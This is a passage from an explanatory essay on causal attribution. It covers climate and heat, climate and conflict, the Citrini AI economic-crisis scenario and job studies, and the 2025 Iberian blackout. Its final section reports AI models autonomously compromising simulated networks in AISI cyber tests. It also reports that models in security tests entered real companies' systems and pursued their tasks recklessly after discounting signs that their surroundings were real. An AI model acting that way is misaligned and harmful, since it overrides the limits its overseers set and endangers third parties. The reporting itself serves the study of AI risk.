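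### Why attribution works for heat

Physicists knew that carbon dioxide traps heat long before anyone counted heatwaves, so researchers needed statistics only to measure an effect that theory already predicted. Long temperature records show what the climate was like when emissions were lower. Heatwaves are also common and similar enough for researchers to apply one method to 213 of them. Researchers can also run a climate model over past decades and compare the results with recorded temperatures, which gives them some reason to trust the model's estimate of what the climate would have been with lower emissions.

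Attribution is also easier because causation runs mostly one way. A heatwave makes people use more electricity for cooling, but this barely changes the amount of carbon dioxide in the air that year. The outcome is a temperature, so nobody has to argue about whether it occurred. The result still depends on how the heatwave is defined. Stott and colleagues studied a whole summer across a continent, whereas the 2025 study, following the disaster database, treated the 2003 heatwave in France as 1 to 20 August. Two teams that define "the 2003 heatwave" differently could report different fractions without contradicting each other.

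Some of these advantages also apply to the first effects on people. Doctors have good data on how death rates rise with temperature, and researchers can use a mortality model to compare deaths in a heatwave with and without emissions. Climate change accounted for about 506 of some 735 heat deaths in central Paris in the summer of 2003, and for 64 of some 315 in Greater London, where the heat was less extreme. But Quilcaille and colleagues warn against simply applying the attributable fraction of a heatwave to the harm it does, because the harm also depends nonlinearly on how exposed and vulnerable people are.

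### From heat to war

Researchers agree far less when the outcome is war. Marshall Burke and others reported in 2009 that African civil wars had been more likely in hotter years. Halvard Buhaug of the Peace Research Institute Oslo re-examined the evidence in 2010 using different statistical models and measures of conflict, and concluded that climate was not to blame. Hsiang and Meng (2014), in *Reconciling disagreement over climate–conflict results in Africa*, replied that Buhaug had left out some statistical tests and got others wrong, and that correct tests gave no reason to reject the original finding.

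By then the debate was about the research as a whole. In *Quantifying the Influence of Climate on Human Conflict* (2013), Solomon Hsiang, Burke and Edward Miguel reanalysed 60 studies and reported "strong causal evidence" that climate affects conflict worldwide. A one-standard-deviation change in temperature or rainfall was associated with a change of about 11 per cent in the risk of conflict between groups.

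Buhaug, Nordkvelle and 24 other researchers (2014) objected in *One effect to rule them all* that most of the studies of modern conflict used overlapping African data, so they were not independent confirmations. The studies also mixed land grabs and riots with civil wars, and the selection rules had left out later work that reached other conclusions. The researchers reran the analysis for civil wars alone, with more climate measures and the previous year's climate. The typical effect fell to 3.5 per cent, and the range around it included large effects in both directions.

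Hsiang, Burke and Miguel (2014), in *Reconciling climate-conflict meta-analyses*, accused Buhaug and colleagues of five errors, including a coding mistake. The most instructive was using that range, which measures the spread of the effects, to judge whether the average effect could be zero. If a hundred people are aged 1 to 100, their ages span almost a century, but their average age is 50.5, and a sample of that size is enough to estimate the average to within about six years. After making corrections, Hsiang and colleagues found a statistically significant effect of 3.9 per cent using their critics' choice of studies, and 10 per cent when they used the climate of the same year. They also calculated that their overall result would disappear only if they had overlooked more than 80 studies as unfavourable as the worst one in their sample. Buhaug and Nordkvelle (2014), in *Climate and conflict*,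 admitted a minor coding error but stood by their main concerns.

Hsiang and colleagues were right about the statistics of an average. But anyone who wants to know what a drought will do in a particular country also needs to know how much the effects vary. Their analysis found that the true effects on conflict between groups varied from study to study, with a standard deviation two thirds as large as the average effect. If those effects followed a bell curve, about 7 per cent would be below zero, meaning that the same weather made conflict less likely. That could happen, for instance, when a drought leaves an armed group without food, or when neighbours have to cooperate over water.

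Later research has narrowed the dispute without ending it. *New Evidence on the Economics of Climate and Conflict* (2024), by Burke, Hsiang, Miguel and a co-author, updated their earlier analysis and found average effects that were smaller than before but still clearly above zero. It covered 80 studies, according to World Commerce Review's *Climate change and conflict*. Results still differ by region. *Climate-related disasters and temperature extremes are not associated with conflict risk* (Ide, Koren and Derrick, 2026) found no link in Fiji, Solomon Islands and Vanuatu. Inside Climate News' *Some Climate Shocks Can Increase the Likelihood of War* (2026) reports a study in which the risk rose once drought passed certain thresholds in vulnerable regions, including parts of Africa and Southeast Asia. Both findings can be correct if the effect of weather on conflict depends on the society.

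### What eleven experts could agree on

In *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict*, Mach, Kraan and colleagues (2019) tried to find out how much the opponents agreed. They chose 11 leading researchers with different views, including Burke and Buhaug, and interviewed each for six to eight hours. The interviewers asked for probabilities and pressed the experts on how they might be wrong. The group then met for two days, and members could revise their answers afterwards.

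All 11 experts agreed that climate had affected armed conflict within countries over the past century. Their best estimates of the share of conflict risk it had influenced ran from 3 to 20 per cent, and 10 per cent was within every expert's range. They also agreed that other causes mattered much more. From a list of 16, they ranked poverty, weak states, inequality between groups and recent violence as particularly influential. They ranked climate low on that list and considered its influence the most uncertain.

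On average, the experts judged that climate had substantially raised the risk in 5 per cent of conflicts so far, with individual answers ranging from 0 to 15 per cent. They put the probability of a substantial increase in risk at 13 per cent with about 2°C of warming since pre-industrial times, and at 26 per cent with about 4°C. Answers for 4°C ranged from 10 to 50 per cent, even though the experts had simplified the question by assuming that societies would stay as they are.

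These numbers estimate the influence of climate as a whole, so they are not attributable fractions for human emissions. The geographer Mike Hulme, in *Climate, armed conflict and the problem of attribution slippage*, criticised the study for blurring climate with climate change. A drought that would have happened anyway still counts as an influence of climate, so the 3 to 20 per cent includes a good deal of ordinary bad weather. Nobody had calculated a p0 for wars in a world without emissions. The estimates are informed expert judgements and have some value, but Mach and colleagues write that "tight causal inference is elusive" for many of the basic questions.

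Social scientists have trouble linking weather to war mainly because they have nothing like the physics that connects carbon dioxide to heat. Weather is about as easy to isolate as any cause they study, because it varies from year to year in every country and wars don't cause droughts. But a failed harvest may push young men into a rebel army or keep them busy finding food, depending on wages, grievances and what the government does. Most of the data also come from the decades after 1945, when colonial empires were breaking up, and the same relationships may not hold in other periods.

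### No tested model of a society without AI

Researchers can identify emissions as a cause of particular heatwaves, even though the atmosphere has feedback loops, chaos and no control group. Even for war, people who had spent years attacking one another's statistics agreed that climate was a contributing cause, though a smaller one than poverty or weak government. This evidence contradicts the strong form of the objection, that complexity rules out causal claims.

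A weaker form of the objection holds that causal claims need a trustworthy estimate of p0, and that such estimates are seldom available for societies. Most of this objection still stands for AI. Nobody has a tested model of a modern society without AI, and AI has been widely used for only a few years. There is no set of similar collapses to compare, so even p1 is unknown. AI's effects are also harder to isolate than those of weather, because companies and governments choose where to use it, and the places that use it most differ from others in many ways. An estimate that assumes societies stay as they are, like the one for a 4°C world, would leave out the social changes that make up much of what people fear from AI.

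Anyone who gives a percentage for AI's share in a future collapse is therefore making a judgement with less evidence than the 11 experts had about climate and war. But the weaker objection applies more to some steps of a proposed route to collapse than to others. Engineers can test what a given failure would do to a power grid, but predictions of how a population would react to a month without power are based on only a few past cases and a lot of opinion. A chain of causes is about as uncertain as its least known link. If researchers knew exactly how much emissions had changed the weather, but put the weather's share in conflict anywhere between 3 and 20 per cent, their answer for the whole chain could still be off by a factor of almost seven.

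## The "2028 Global Intelligence Crisis": a scenario of economic collapse and the evidence on jobs

In February 2026 the American investment research firm Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a story written with the investor Alap Shah in which AI wrecks the US economy in about two years. It takes the form of a memo from June 2028, when unemployment has reached 10.2 per cent and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares, has fallen 38 per cent from its October 2026 highs. Citrini called it "a scenario, not a prediction", but it sets out every step from better software to failing loans, often with figures and dates, so it is much easier to check than a general warning about AI.

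### From better software to bad loans

The scenario begins in late 2025, when AI coding tools become good enough for a company to copy business software that it used to rent. Software firms have to cut their prices. Many also charge per user, so a customer that lays off 15 per cent of its staff cancels 15 per cent of its licences. The software firms respond by laying off staff and spending the savings on AI, and other companies with large office staffs soon do the same.

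In the scenario, AI agents (programs that act on a user's behalf) are comparing prices for travel, insurance and takeaway food by early 2027. Companies that profited from their customers' habits and impatience lose their margins. Commissions for buyers' estate agents fall from as much as 3 per cent to under 1 per cent.

In the scenario, dismissed office workers take worse jobs. One former product manager goes from earning $180,000 a year to $45,000 as an Uber driver, and as many people like her start driving, other drivers' pay falls. People who still have office jobs save more in case they lose them. Citrini and Shah say the top tenth of earners account for more than half of all consumer spending, so a 2 per cent fall in white-collar employment cuts non-essential spending by 3 or 4 per cent. As their sales fall, companies dismiss more people and buy more AI.

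The damage then spreads to finance. Private lenders had made large loans to software companies, assuming that customers would keep renewing their subscriptions, and from mid-2027 those loans start to default. Much of the money came from life insurers, and regulators tell them to hold more capital against such loans just when capital is hard to raise. Markets crash in November 2027. By June 2028 house prices are down 11 per cent in San Francisco, and more borrowers with excellent credit records are falling behind on their mortgages. Citrini and Shah do not describe a full mortgage crisis, but they suggest one may be coming.

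AI starts this chain, but the same layoffs would have led to a smaller crash if the insurers had held safer loans. AI and risky lending could therefore each have a high attributable fraction for the crash, as the technology and the weak institutions did in the invented society.

The essay appeared on Sunday 22 February, and the next day the Dow Jones index fell by more than 800 points. The newsletter writer Linas, in *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*, attributes the whole fall to the essay. The economist Paul Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, writes only that it "may have played a role". Investors had other worries that week, since the Supreme Court had just ruled against President Trump's tariffs, he had imposed new ones, and an attack on Iran looked possible. The falls in the shares of companies the essay named are better evidence of its influence. DoorDash,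 the delivery company that Citrini and Shah used as their main example of a ruined middleman, lost 6.6 per cent, and the investment firm KKR lost 9 per cent.

### The spiral in numbers

Citrini and Shah call the process a "feedback loop with no natural brake". Whether that is right depends on how much further income each round of losses destroys. Suppose AI takes away 100 of wages, and the fall in spending that follows costs other workers 100r, so that they spend less too. As with the loop between fakes and distrust, the total is

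100/(1 − r)

The total loss is 200 if r is 0.5, 500 if r is 0.8, and 1,000 if r is 0.9. It grows without limit only if r reaches 1.

An example in the essay allows a rough estimate of r. A company that used to spend $100 million on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its workers have lost $30 million and its AI suppliers have gained $15 million. The other $15 million has gone to the owners as profit or to customers as lower prices.

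The rest of the calculation needs invented numbers. Suppose the workers cut their spending by $24 million, while the AI suppliers and the people they pay spend an extra $9 million within the country, and the owners and customers spend an extra $3 million. Total spending then falls by $12 million, or $40 for every $100 of lost wages. If each dollar of lost spending costs workers another dollar in wages, r is 0.4 and the total loss is $167 for every $100 of wages initially lost.

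If the people who gained spent none of their gains in the country, r would be 0.8 and the total would be 500, which is terrible but limited. To bring r up to 1, companies would have to cut wages by $1.25 for every dollar of lost sales. In an ordinary recession they usually cut wages by less than a dollar, because lower profits and lower imports absorb part of the loss. In Citrini and Shah's scenario, by contrast, a company that loses sales dismisses the workers it no longer needs and also replaces some of those it does need, to protect its profits. Their claim that the loop has no brake depends heavily on that step, which they support with a plausible story about company boards rather than data.

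Several things would push r up. Workers with large mortgages must cut other spending sharply when their pay falls. People who fear for their jobs save more, banks that suffer losses lend less, and the owners of AI companies may be too rich to spend much of what they gain. Unemployment benefits, tax cuts and lower interest rates would push r down. So would lower prices, new kinds of work, and spending on data centres that employs local builders and electricians.

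AI could also do great harm with r well below 1. The formula starts from a single loss, but AI keeps improving, so there could be a new loss every quarter. If AI directly destroyed another 100 in wages each quarter and r was 0.5, the total loss would soon be growing by 200 a quarter. Half of that growth would come from the loop, and a government could reduce it by supporting spending. The other half would come directly from AI and would continue for as long as companies kept replacing people.

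### The rebuttals

Most of the essay's critics argue, in effect, that r is small. Krugman agrees that people who lose from AI will spend less, but argues that large productivity gains would also lower prices and raise other people's real incomes, so those people would spend more. He sees no reason for total spending to fall. If he is right, the $12 million gap in the example above would close and r would be about zero. He could not think of a case in which technological disruption of an industry had caused a general economic crisis. The technology boom of the 1990s did lead to a recession, but only when it ended.

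The one exception Krugman allows is that losers who were deeply in debt might cut their spending by much more than the winners increased theirs, but he sees no evidence of such debt. Citrini and Shah do give a reason to worry about debt, since Americans owe about $13 trillion on their mortgages and lenders assumed that borrowers would keep roughly the same income. But the borrowers in their story made 20 per cent down payments and have good credit records, so many of them could sell their homes and repay their loans unless prices fell a long way. Krugman also misreads the essay when he writes that it doesn't stress the replacement of workers, since that is what starts the spiral.

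The trading firm Citadel Securities published the most detailed reply two days after the essay. In *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis*, Flight (2026) points out that unemployment was 4.28 per cent, that job advertisements for software engineers had risen 11 per cent in a year, and that the share of people using AI at work every day was fairly stable. These figures are good evidence that no spiral had begun by February 2026, but weaker evidence about 2028, because the essay assumes that AI will be much more capable by then.

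Flight's point about computing costs concerns the future more directly. If companies tried to replace office workers on a huge scale, they would need far more computing power, and its price would rise. Once computing cost more than wages for a given task, companies would stop replacing people in that task. This is the kind of natural brake that Citrini and Shah say is missing. Its strength depends on how quickly chips and software become cheaper, and in the essay they get cheaper every quarter.

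He also argues that output can't rise while total demand collapses, because a country's output equals, by an accounting rule, the total of consumption, investment, government spending and net exports. That counts against the essay's notion of "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy. But the rule does allow a boom in data centres alongside falling consumption, which is roughly what the essay describes for 2026. It also allows the recession that the essay describes for 2027, when output falls as well.

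According to Flight, a lasting fall in demand would require much faster adoption, near-total replacement of workers, no response from government, hardly any new investment and no limit on computing power. These conditions are too strict a test for a severe recession, since American unemployment reached 10 per cent in October 2009 without any of them. They are a more reasonable test of the claim that the slump would never correct itself.

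The deepest disagreement is about whether new work would appear for people. Flight expects it to, as it did after steam power, electricity and computers. Citrini and Shah accept that history, but reply that every new job in the past "required a human to perform it", whereas AI could learn the new jobs too. The history can't settle the disagreement, because none of those earlier technologies could do most office work.

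Daly mentions several other critics in *The Convergence Problem*. Mike Konczal put the essay's argument about who gains and who loses into formal models of the whole economy, and Noah Smith called the scenario "just a scary story".

Shah answered in Bloomberg's *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026) by proposing a tax on windfall gains from AI to cushion job losses, which fits Flight's point that the outcome depends on what governments do. He also described a scenario in which companies cut 5 per cent of white-collar workers within 18 months. The essay puts white-collar workers at half of all employment, so this would be 2.5 per cent of all jobs. If none of them found other work, unemployment would rise from 4.28 to about 6.7 per cent. Reaching 10.2 per cent would take either more dismissals or a strong spiral.

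By June, Citrini (2026), in *Macro Memo*, was "medium-term bullish" on the American economy and share prices. This may be consistent with the essay, in which share prices also rise until October 2026.

### How 2026 turned out

Some of the essay's imagined figures are for late 2026, so it is already possible to compare them with what happened.

| | In the essay | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 in October 2026 | close to 8,000 | 7,807 on 12 October |
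| Job openings in October 2026 | under 5.5 million | 7.7 million |
| Yield on ten-year government bonds | falls from 4.3% to 3.2% over four months | 5.08% on 2 December |
| Unemployment | 10.2% in June 2028 | 4.0% in November 2026 |

The share price forecast was close. The S&P 500 was up 14 per cent for the year on 12 October, according to EconoTimes' *S&P 500 Closes Oct. 12 Lower, 2026 Price Return Reaches 14.05%* (2026). It also set a record in October and then fell by 10 per cent, as Associated Press' *U.S. stocks tumble, and the S&P 500 drops* (2026) reported. But Inquisitr's *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off* (2026) attributes the sell-off partly to doubts that companies could earn enough from their spending on AI infrastructure. In the essay, shares fall for nearly the opposite reason, which is that AI works too well and consumers run out of money.

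The essay was wrong about job openings, which were at their highest since May 2024, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). It was also wrong about bond yields, which drop in the story because investors expect weak spending and falling prices. Actual inflation was 3.7 per cent, and Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026) reported that traders almost unanimously expected the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to raise interest rates in December. Central banks don't normally raise rates when consumer demand is collapsing.

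Low unemployment is weaker evidence against the essay, because unemployment in the scenario also stays steady through 2026, and the essay describes a recession only by the second quarter of 2027. The official rate also counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work. In November 2026, employers cut 6,000 jobs, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, but unemployment still fell because the labour force shrank by 178,000. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, puts the decline in the labour force over the year at 1 million. Even if all of those people had wanted jobs, unemployment would have been only about 4.6 per cent.

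Economists disagreed about what the November report meant. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics thought it was excellent, because nearly everyone who wanted a job had one. Dean Baker of the Center for Economic and Policy Research, quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), pointed to near-zero net immigration. With few new workers arriving, the economy needs few new jobs to keep unemployment steady. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the slowdown to high interest rates and inflation. None of these explanations depends on AI, and AI may even have created some jobs, since heavy AI investment helped manufacturing add 13,000.

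Real wages fell in 2026, as they do in the essay. Hourly pay rose by 3 per cent, less than prices did. In the essay, displaced office workers push wages down, but in November 2026 inflation was enough to explain the fall.

### Has AI reduced employment?

National employment totals can't show whether AI has put particular people out of work, so economists compare groups that AI should affect differently. The best-known study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), used monthly payroll records from ADP, the largest American payroll software provider. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by 16 per cent relative to less exposed ones. Employment of experienced workers stayed stable. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do the work rather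 than to help them do it.

Interest rates and earlier over-hiring are the main rival explanations. Companies, especially in technology, hired heavily after the pandemic and then slowed hiring when borrowing became expensive. To remove these effects, Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for shocks to each firm. Suppose a bank with high borrowing costs employs 10 per cent fewer young people in every occupation. Comparing its young programmers with its young security guards shows no effect, because both groups shrink by the same percentage. If the number of young programmers falls by a larger percentage, something else must be reducing it.

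Over-hiring could still explain the decline if companies of every kind had taken on too many young programmers in particular. The decline remained when the three economists excluded technology firms, and also when they excluded occupations that people can do from home. This makes over-hiring a less likely explanation, but banks and shops also employ programmers and may have over-hired too.

The three economists published a revised version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* on 12 August 2026, with data up to June. The Chinese business news site 虎嗅网 reports in *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* (2026) that the gap for young workers had widened from about 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent, mostly because companies were hiring fewer of them rather than dismissing them. The economists found no widespread replacement of workers across the whole economy. The 15 and 19 per cent figures are simple comparisons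 that do not control for firms, so they are not comparable with the earlier 16 per cent figure.

A gap of 19 per cent also doesn't mean that 19 per cent of young workers lost their jobs. If employment fell from 100 to 90 in exposed occupations and rose from 100 to 111 in others, the gap would be 19 per cent, although only 10 per cent of the exposed jobs would have disappeared.

The revision also gives reasons for caution. The gap is smaller after controlling for education, and part of it began to open before generative AI was widely used. It is larger in ADP's data than in some national surveys. With improved data, the results also depend more on the choice of statistical model once the economists control for each firm's overall hiring, which weakens their best defence against the rival explanations. AI is still a plausible cause of part of the gap, but 19 per cent is not a reliable estimate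 of its effect.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) did not find the same effect in the government's monthly household survey. Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, had worried that 2026 graduates might face their highest unemployment in years. But recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026 had not risen significantly from previous summers, either on its own or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees, whom high interest rates should also affect. Counting people who had stopped looking but still wanted a job added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but the increase in 2026 was still not significant.

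Both studies could be right, because they measure different things. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a café isn't counted among the programmers in ADP's records, but counts as employed in the household survey. So AI could be closing off some careers without making many people unemployed. Interference between the comparison groups could also hide an effect. If AI makes it harder for young people without degrees to find work in customer service, both groups suffer and the difference between them stays small. Fairlie and Wu did find some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was related to whether an occupation can be done remotely, which could point to causes other than AI, such as companies moving work abroad.

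Two well-known studies from 2025 also found little effect. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. They compared workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use with workers whose employers did not, all within the same national economy and under the same interest rates. They found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any occupation, and could rule out average effects larger than about 1 per cent. But their surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before companies widely used AI agents that can complete long tasks alone.

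In October 2025, the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, measured how quickly the mix of American occupations had changed since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and compared this with the years when computers and the internet were spreading. The mix was changing slightly faster than in those periods, but the change had begun before ChatGPT. This method tests whether the labour market as a whole is changing in an unusual way. It isn't designed to separate the effects of AI from those of interest rates, and a shift confined to 22-year-olds in a few occupations would barely affect the result.

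SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a survey of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in summer 2026. About 3 per cent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while 9 per cent reported a promotion or other advancement that they connected with it. But workers may not know why they lost a job, and they can't report losing one that a company never advertised. If AI mainly reduces hiring, as the ADP data suggest, such surveys will miss most of its effect.

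### Lost jobs, economic crisis and collapse

The studies do not rule out a real effect on young people in exposed occupations, but it would be a small start to a spiral. If those workers made up 2 per cent of all employees (an invented figure), a 19 per cent shortfall would equal about 0.4 per cent of jobs. With r at 0.5, the spiral would double that to 0.8 per cent, assuming that the missing workers earned average pay and found no other work. By comparison, raising unemployment from 4.0 to 10.2 per cent would put more than 10 million more people out of work. AI could still do that if companies began to replace experienced workers too, and AI systems have improved quickly since most of these data were collected.

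Even large job losses would cause a financial crisis only if lenders also held many loans that depended on the lost incomes, and the government and the central bank did too little or acted too late. Citrini and Shah's account of private lending deserves attention because regulators can examine it now, without forecasting what AI will do. For instance, they can find out how much life insurers have lent to software companies.

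Even the full crisis in the essay is not a societal collapse, although eFinancialCareers' *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI* mentions that it has been described as "civilisational and financial breakdown". In the essay's June 2028, statisticians still publish the unemployment rate, regulators still supervise insurers, most people still pay their mortgages, and the government is considering proposals for relief. The essay's unemployment rate of 10.2 per cent is only slightly higher than the 2009 peak. In 1933 about a quarter of American workers had no job, yet the country kept its constitution, courts and elections. Mass unemployment has helped bring down governments elsewhere, but for that to happen in the essay's America, political institutions would have to fail as well as lenders.

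## The Iberian blackout and AI that can break into networks: from outage to collapse

Food, water, phones and payments all depend on electricity, so a long power failure would damage a society more directly than the job losses and bad loans in Citrini and Shah's essay. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in about 90 seconds. The blackout was an accident, and investigators know almost second by second how it unfolded, so it is a good case for judging what an attacker with AI could add.

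### How the Iberian grid failed

European law requires a panel of experts to investigate any blackout of this size. The panel for this blackout had 49 members from grid operators and regulators, and was led by experts from Austria and Hungary. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) as a briefing on the panel's final report. The briefing calls the blackout the most severe on the continent's grid in over twenty years and the first to result from excessive voltage.

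Lightly loaded power lines push the grid's voltage up. Operators keep it down partly by having power stations absorb *reactive power*, the part of an alternating current's power that moves back and forth without doing any work. Around noon, power began to swing between parts of the European grid. The Spanish and French operators calmed the swings by switching on extra lines and reducing the flow between their countries, but this left the lines more lightly loaded and the voltage higher, though still within the permitted range. Then generators began to disconnect. The times below come from ENTSO-E, except the last, which comes from the trade publication Digital Substation, as does the total demand lost.

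| Time | Event | Power lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants in Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Solar and wind plants in five provinces disconnect | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe | |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect | |
| 12:33:29 | Full blackout | 31,538 MW of demand |

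Including smaller losses, Spain had lost about 2,500 MW before the point of no return, equal to only 8 per cent of what the two countries were using. The losses then spread through a feedback loop. Generators disconnect automatically at high voltage to prevent damage. Each one that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and reached the limit at other plants. Engineers had designed the automatic defences mainly for a shortage of power, when cutting off some customers brings demand back down to supply. Here, cutting off customers reduced the load on the lines but did not lower the voltage.

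Operators restarted the Spanish grid with electricity from France and Morocco and with black-start plants, which are power stations that can start without outside power. Some of the first attempts failed, according to Power Peak Digest, but eight islands of working grid were running by 15:30. Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored at 00:22, about 12 hours after the blackout, and Spain's at 04:00, after about 15 and a half hours. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, reports that it had restored 99.95 per cent of demand by 07:00. The blackout had stranded train passengers, and several people had died, some from home generator fumes. But no part of either country's political or economic organisation had collapsed.

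### Who was to blame

The Spanish government published its own findings in June 2025. It concluded that Red Eléctrica had scheduled too few conventional power stations to control the voltage, and that some of those it did schedule had not helped control it as they should have. Red Eléctrica replied that its planning had been sound and blamed the power stations. The power companies' association blamed Red Eléctrica.

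Each side can use some of the panel's evidence against the other. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) reports that a generating unit in Andalusia became unavailable the evening before the blackout. Another unit replaced it overnight, but in the morning Red Eléctrica decided that no replacement was needed for the rest of the day. Red Eléctrica also used large coils called shunt reactors to help control voltage, and staff switched them by hand. At 12:32 only about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was connected, and staff had no time to connect the rest.

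Some conventional generators broke a rule on how closely they must follow their reactive power targets. But the rule did not specify how quickly they had to respond, and breaking it had no economic consequence, so regulators share the responsibility. According to Digital Substation, at least ten of the disconnections also broke the applicable requirements.

Renewable energy became part of the argument because Spain depends on it heavily and plans to close its nuclear plants. Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. EPRI (2025), an American research institute for the power industry, points out that Spain had for many years required these plants to be able to control voltage but had never used the capability. The same solar plants with different settings would have helped to hold the voltage down. The panel can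 therefore list the behaviour of renewable plants among the causes without contradicting Damian Cortinas, the chair of ENTSO-E's board, who denies that the growing share of renewables played a role.

The panel found no single root cause, but several factors that together produced the blackout. Sanchez Molina, in *Shedding light on the Iberian blackout*, judged that the panel's earlier account of events fundamentally matched the government's. Epidemiologists call such a combination of factors a "causal pie". If better settings at the solar plants would have prevented the blackout, and faster switching of the reactors would have too, then the poor settings and the slow switching each have an attributable fraction of 100 per cent.

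Experts could agree on why the grid failed, even though it is a complex system with a fast feedback loop, because its physics is well understood and instruments had recorded the voltage at many points. But the panel had great difficulty getting good data from several Spanish companies, and there were too few instruments to reconstruct every swing in the last minutes. The panel left liability to national authorities.

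### What AI models have broken into

The Sun Malaysia reported that Cortinas also said nothing in the findings indicated a cyber-attack. The blackout is therefore evidence of how a grid can fail by accident, but not of whether an attacker using AI could do worse.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks to see whether a model can break into them without human help. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended simulated network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that two OpenAI models have compromised a much better protected one, in which the institute had deliberately left no way in.

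GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in 12 runs give 95 per cent confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed at least 78 per cent of the time under the same conditions.

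For the test, AISI had switched off the safeguards that limit help with hacking in the public version. The network had automated security controls but no security team watching it, so the test could not measure whether a model would escape notice or do lasting damage. The network was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, roughly as if an attacker already had a foothold inside. AISI nonetheless considers the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because it shows what the models did in one environment rather than the most they could do.

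Other models have entered real systems by mistake. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached such systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. Anthropic disclosed four of these incidents between 30 July and 9 September. Its staff had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed a similar intrusion into another company, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered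 three companies' systems.

Most of the organisations affected that summer had left basic weaknesses open. AISI's network was well protected, but it was simulated and nobody was monitoring it. Neither case is evidence about a real, well-protected network with people actively defending it, which a national grid operator ought to have.

### From an intrusion to a national failure

To turn an intrusion into a collapse, an attacker would have to gain control of equipment, make many services fail at once, and prevent their recovery until people had permanently lost food, water and public order. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that evidence for one step in such a chain is not necessarily evidence for the others.

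Breaking into a company's office computers does not give an attacker control of its machinery, which usually runs on separate systems. AISI tests whether models can attack such systems using a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes as an industrial control system. AISI reported that a later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, the first success by any model. In December 2015, human hackers attacked a real power grid and cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. Staff drove to the substations, switched the equipment back on by hand, and restored the supply within about six hours.

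So this step is possible, and AI may let more people take it. *Cyber chief*, a press release from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), predicts AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years. But many attacks on infrastructure fail or reach only the office computers.

After an outage, the next step towards collapse is failure across many services. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) suggests that a mistake in a power grid run by AI could cause a widespread blackout and a "complete halt of a functioning society", though it presents this as a possibility that has not been observed. The April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal was a brief test of whether losing power halts a society. It lasted less than a day and stopped much of ordinary life at once, but both societies kept functioning, with police, hospitals and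 broadcasters on backup power.

### Shared weaknesses and spreading failures

Many services can fail together for two reasons. One failure can spread from part to part, as the rise in voltage did in Spain, or many systems can share a weakness and fail at once. The second happened in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines, hospitals and banks in many countries stopped work on the same day, although no computer had infected another.

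*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) applies this distinction to AI. If hundreds of services rely on one model, an error in that model appears in all of them. Different models can also fail together if developers trained them on similar data, so a bank, a hospital and a water company that bought different models might wrongly believe their systems were independent.

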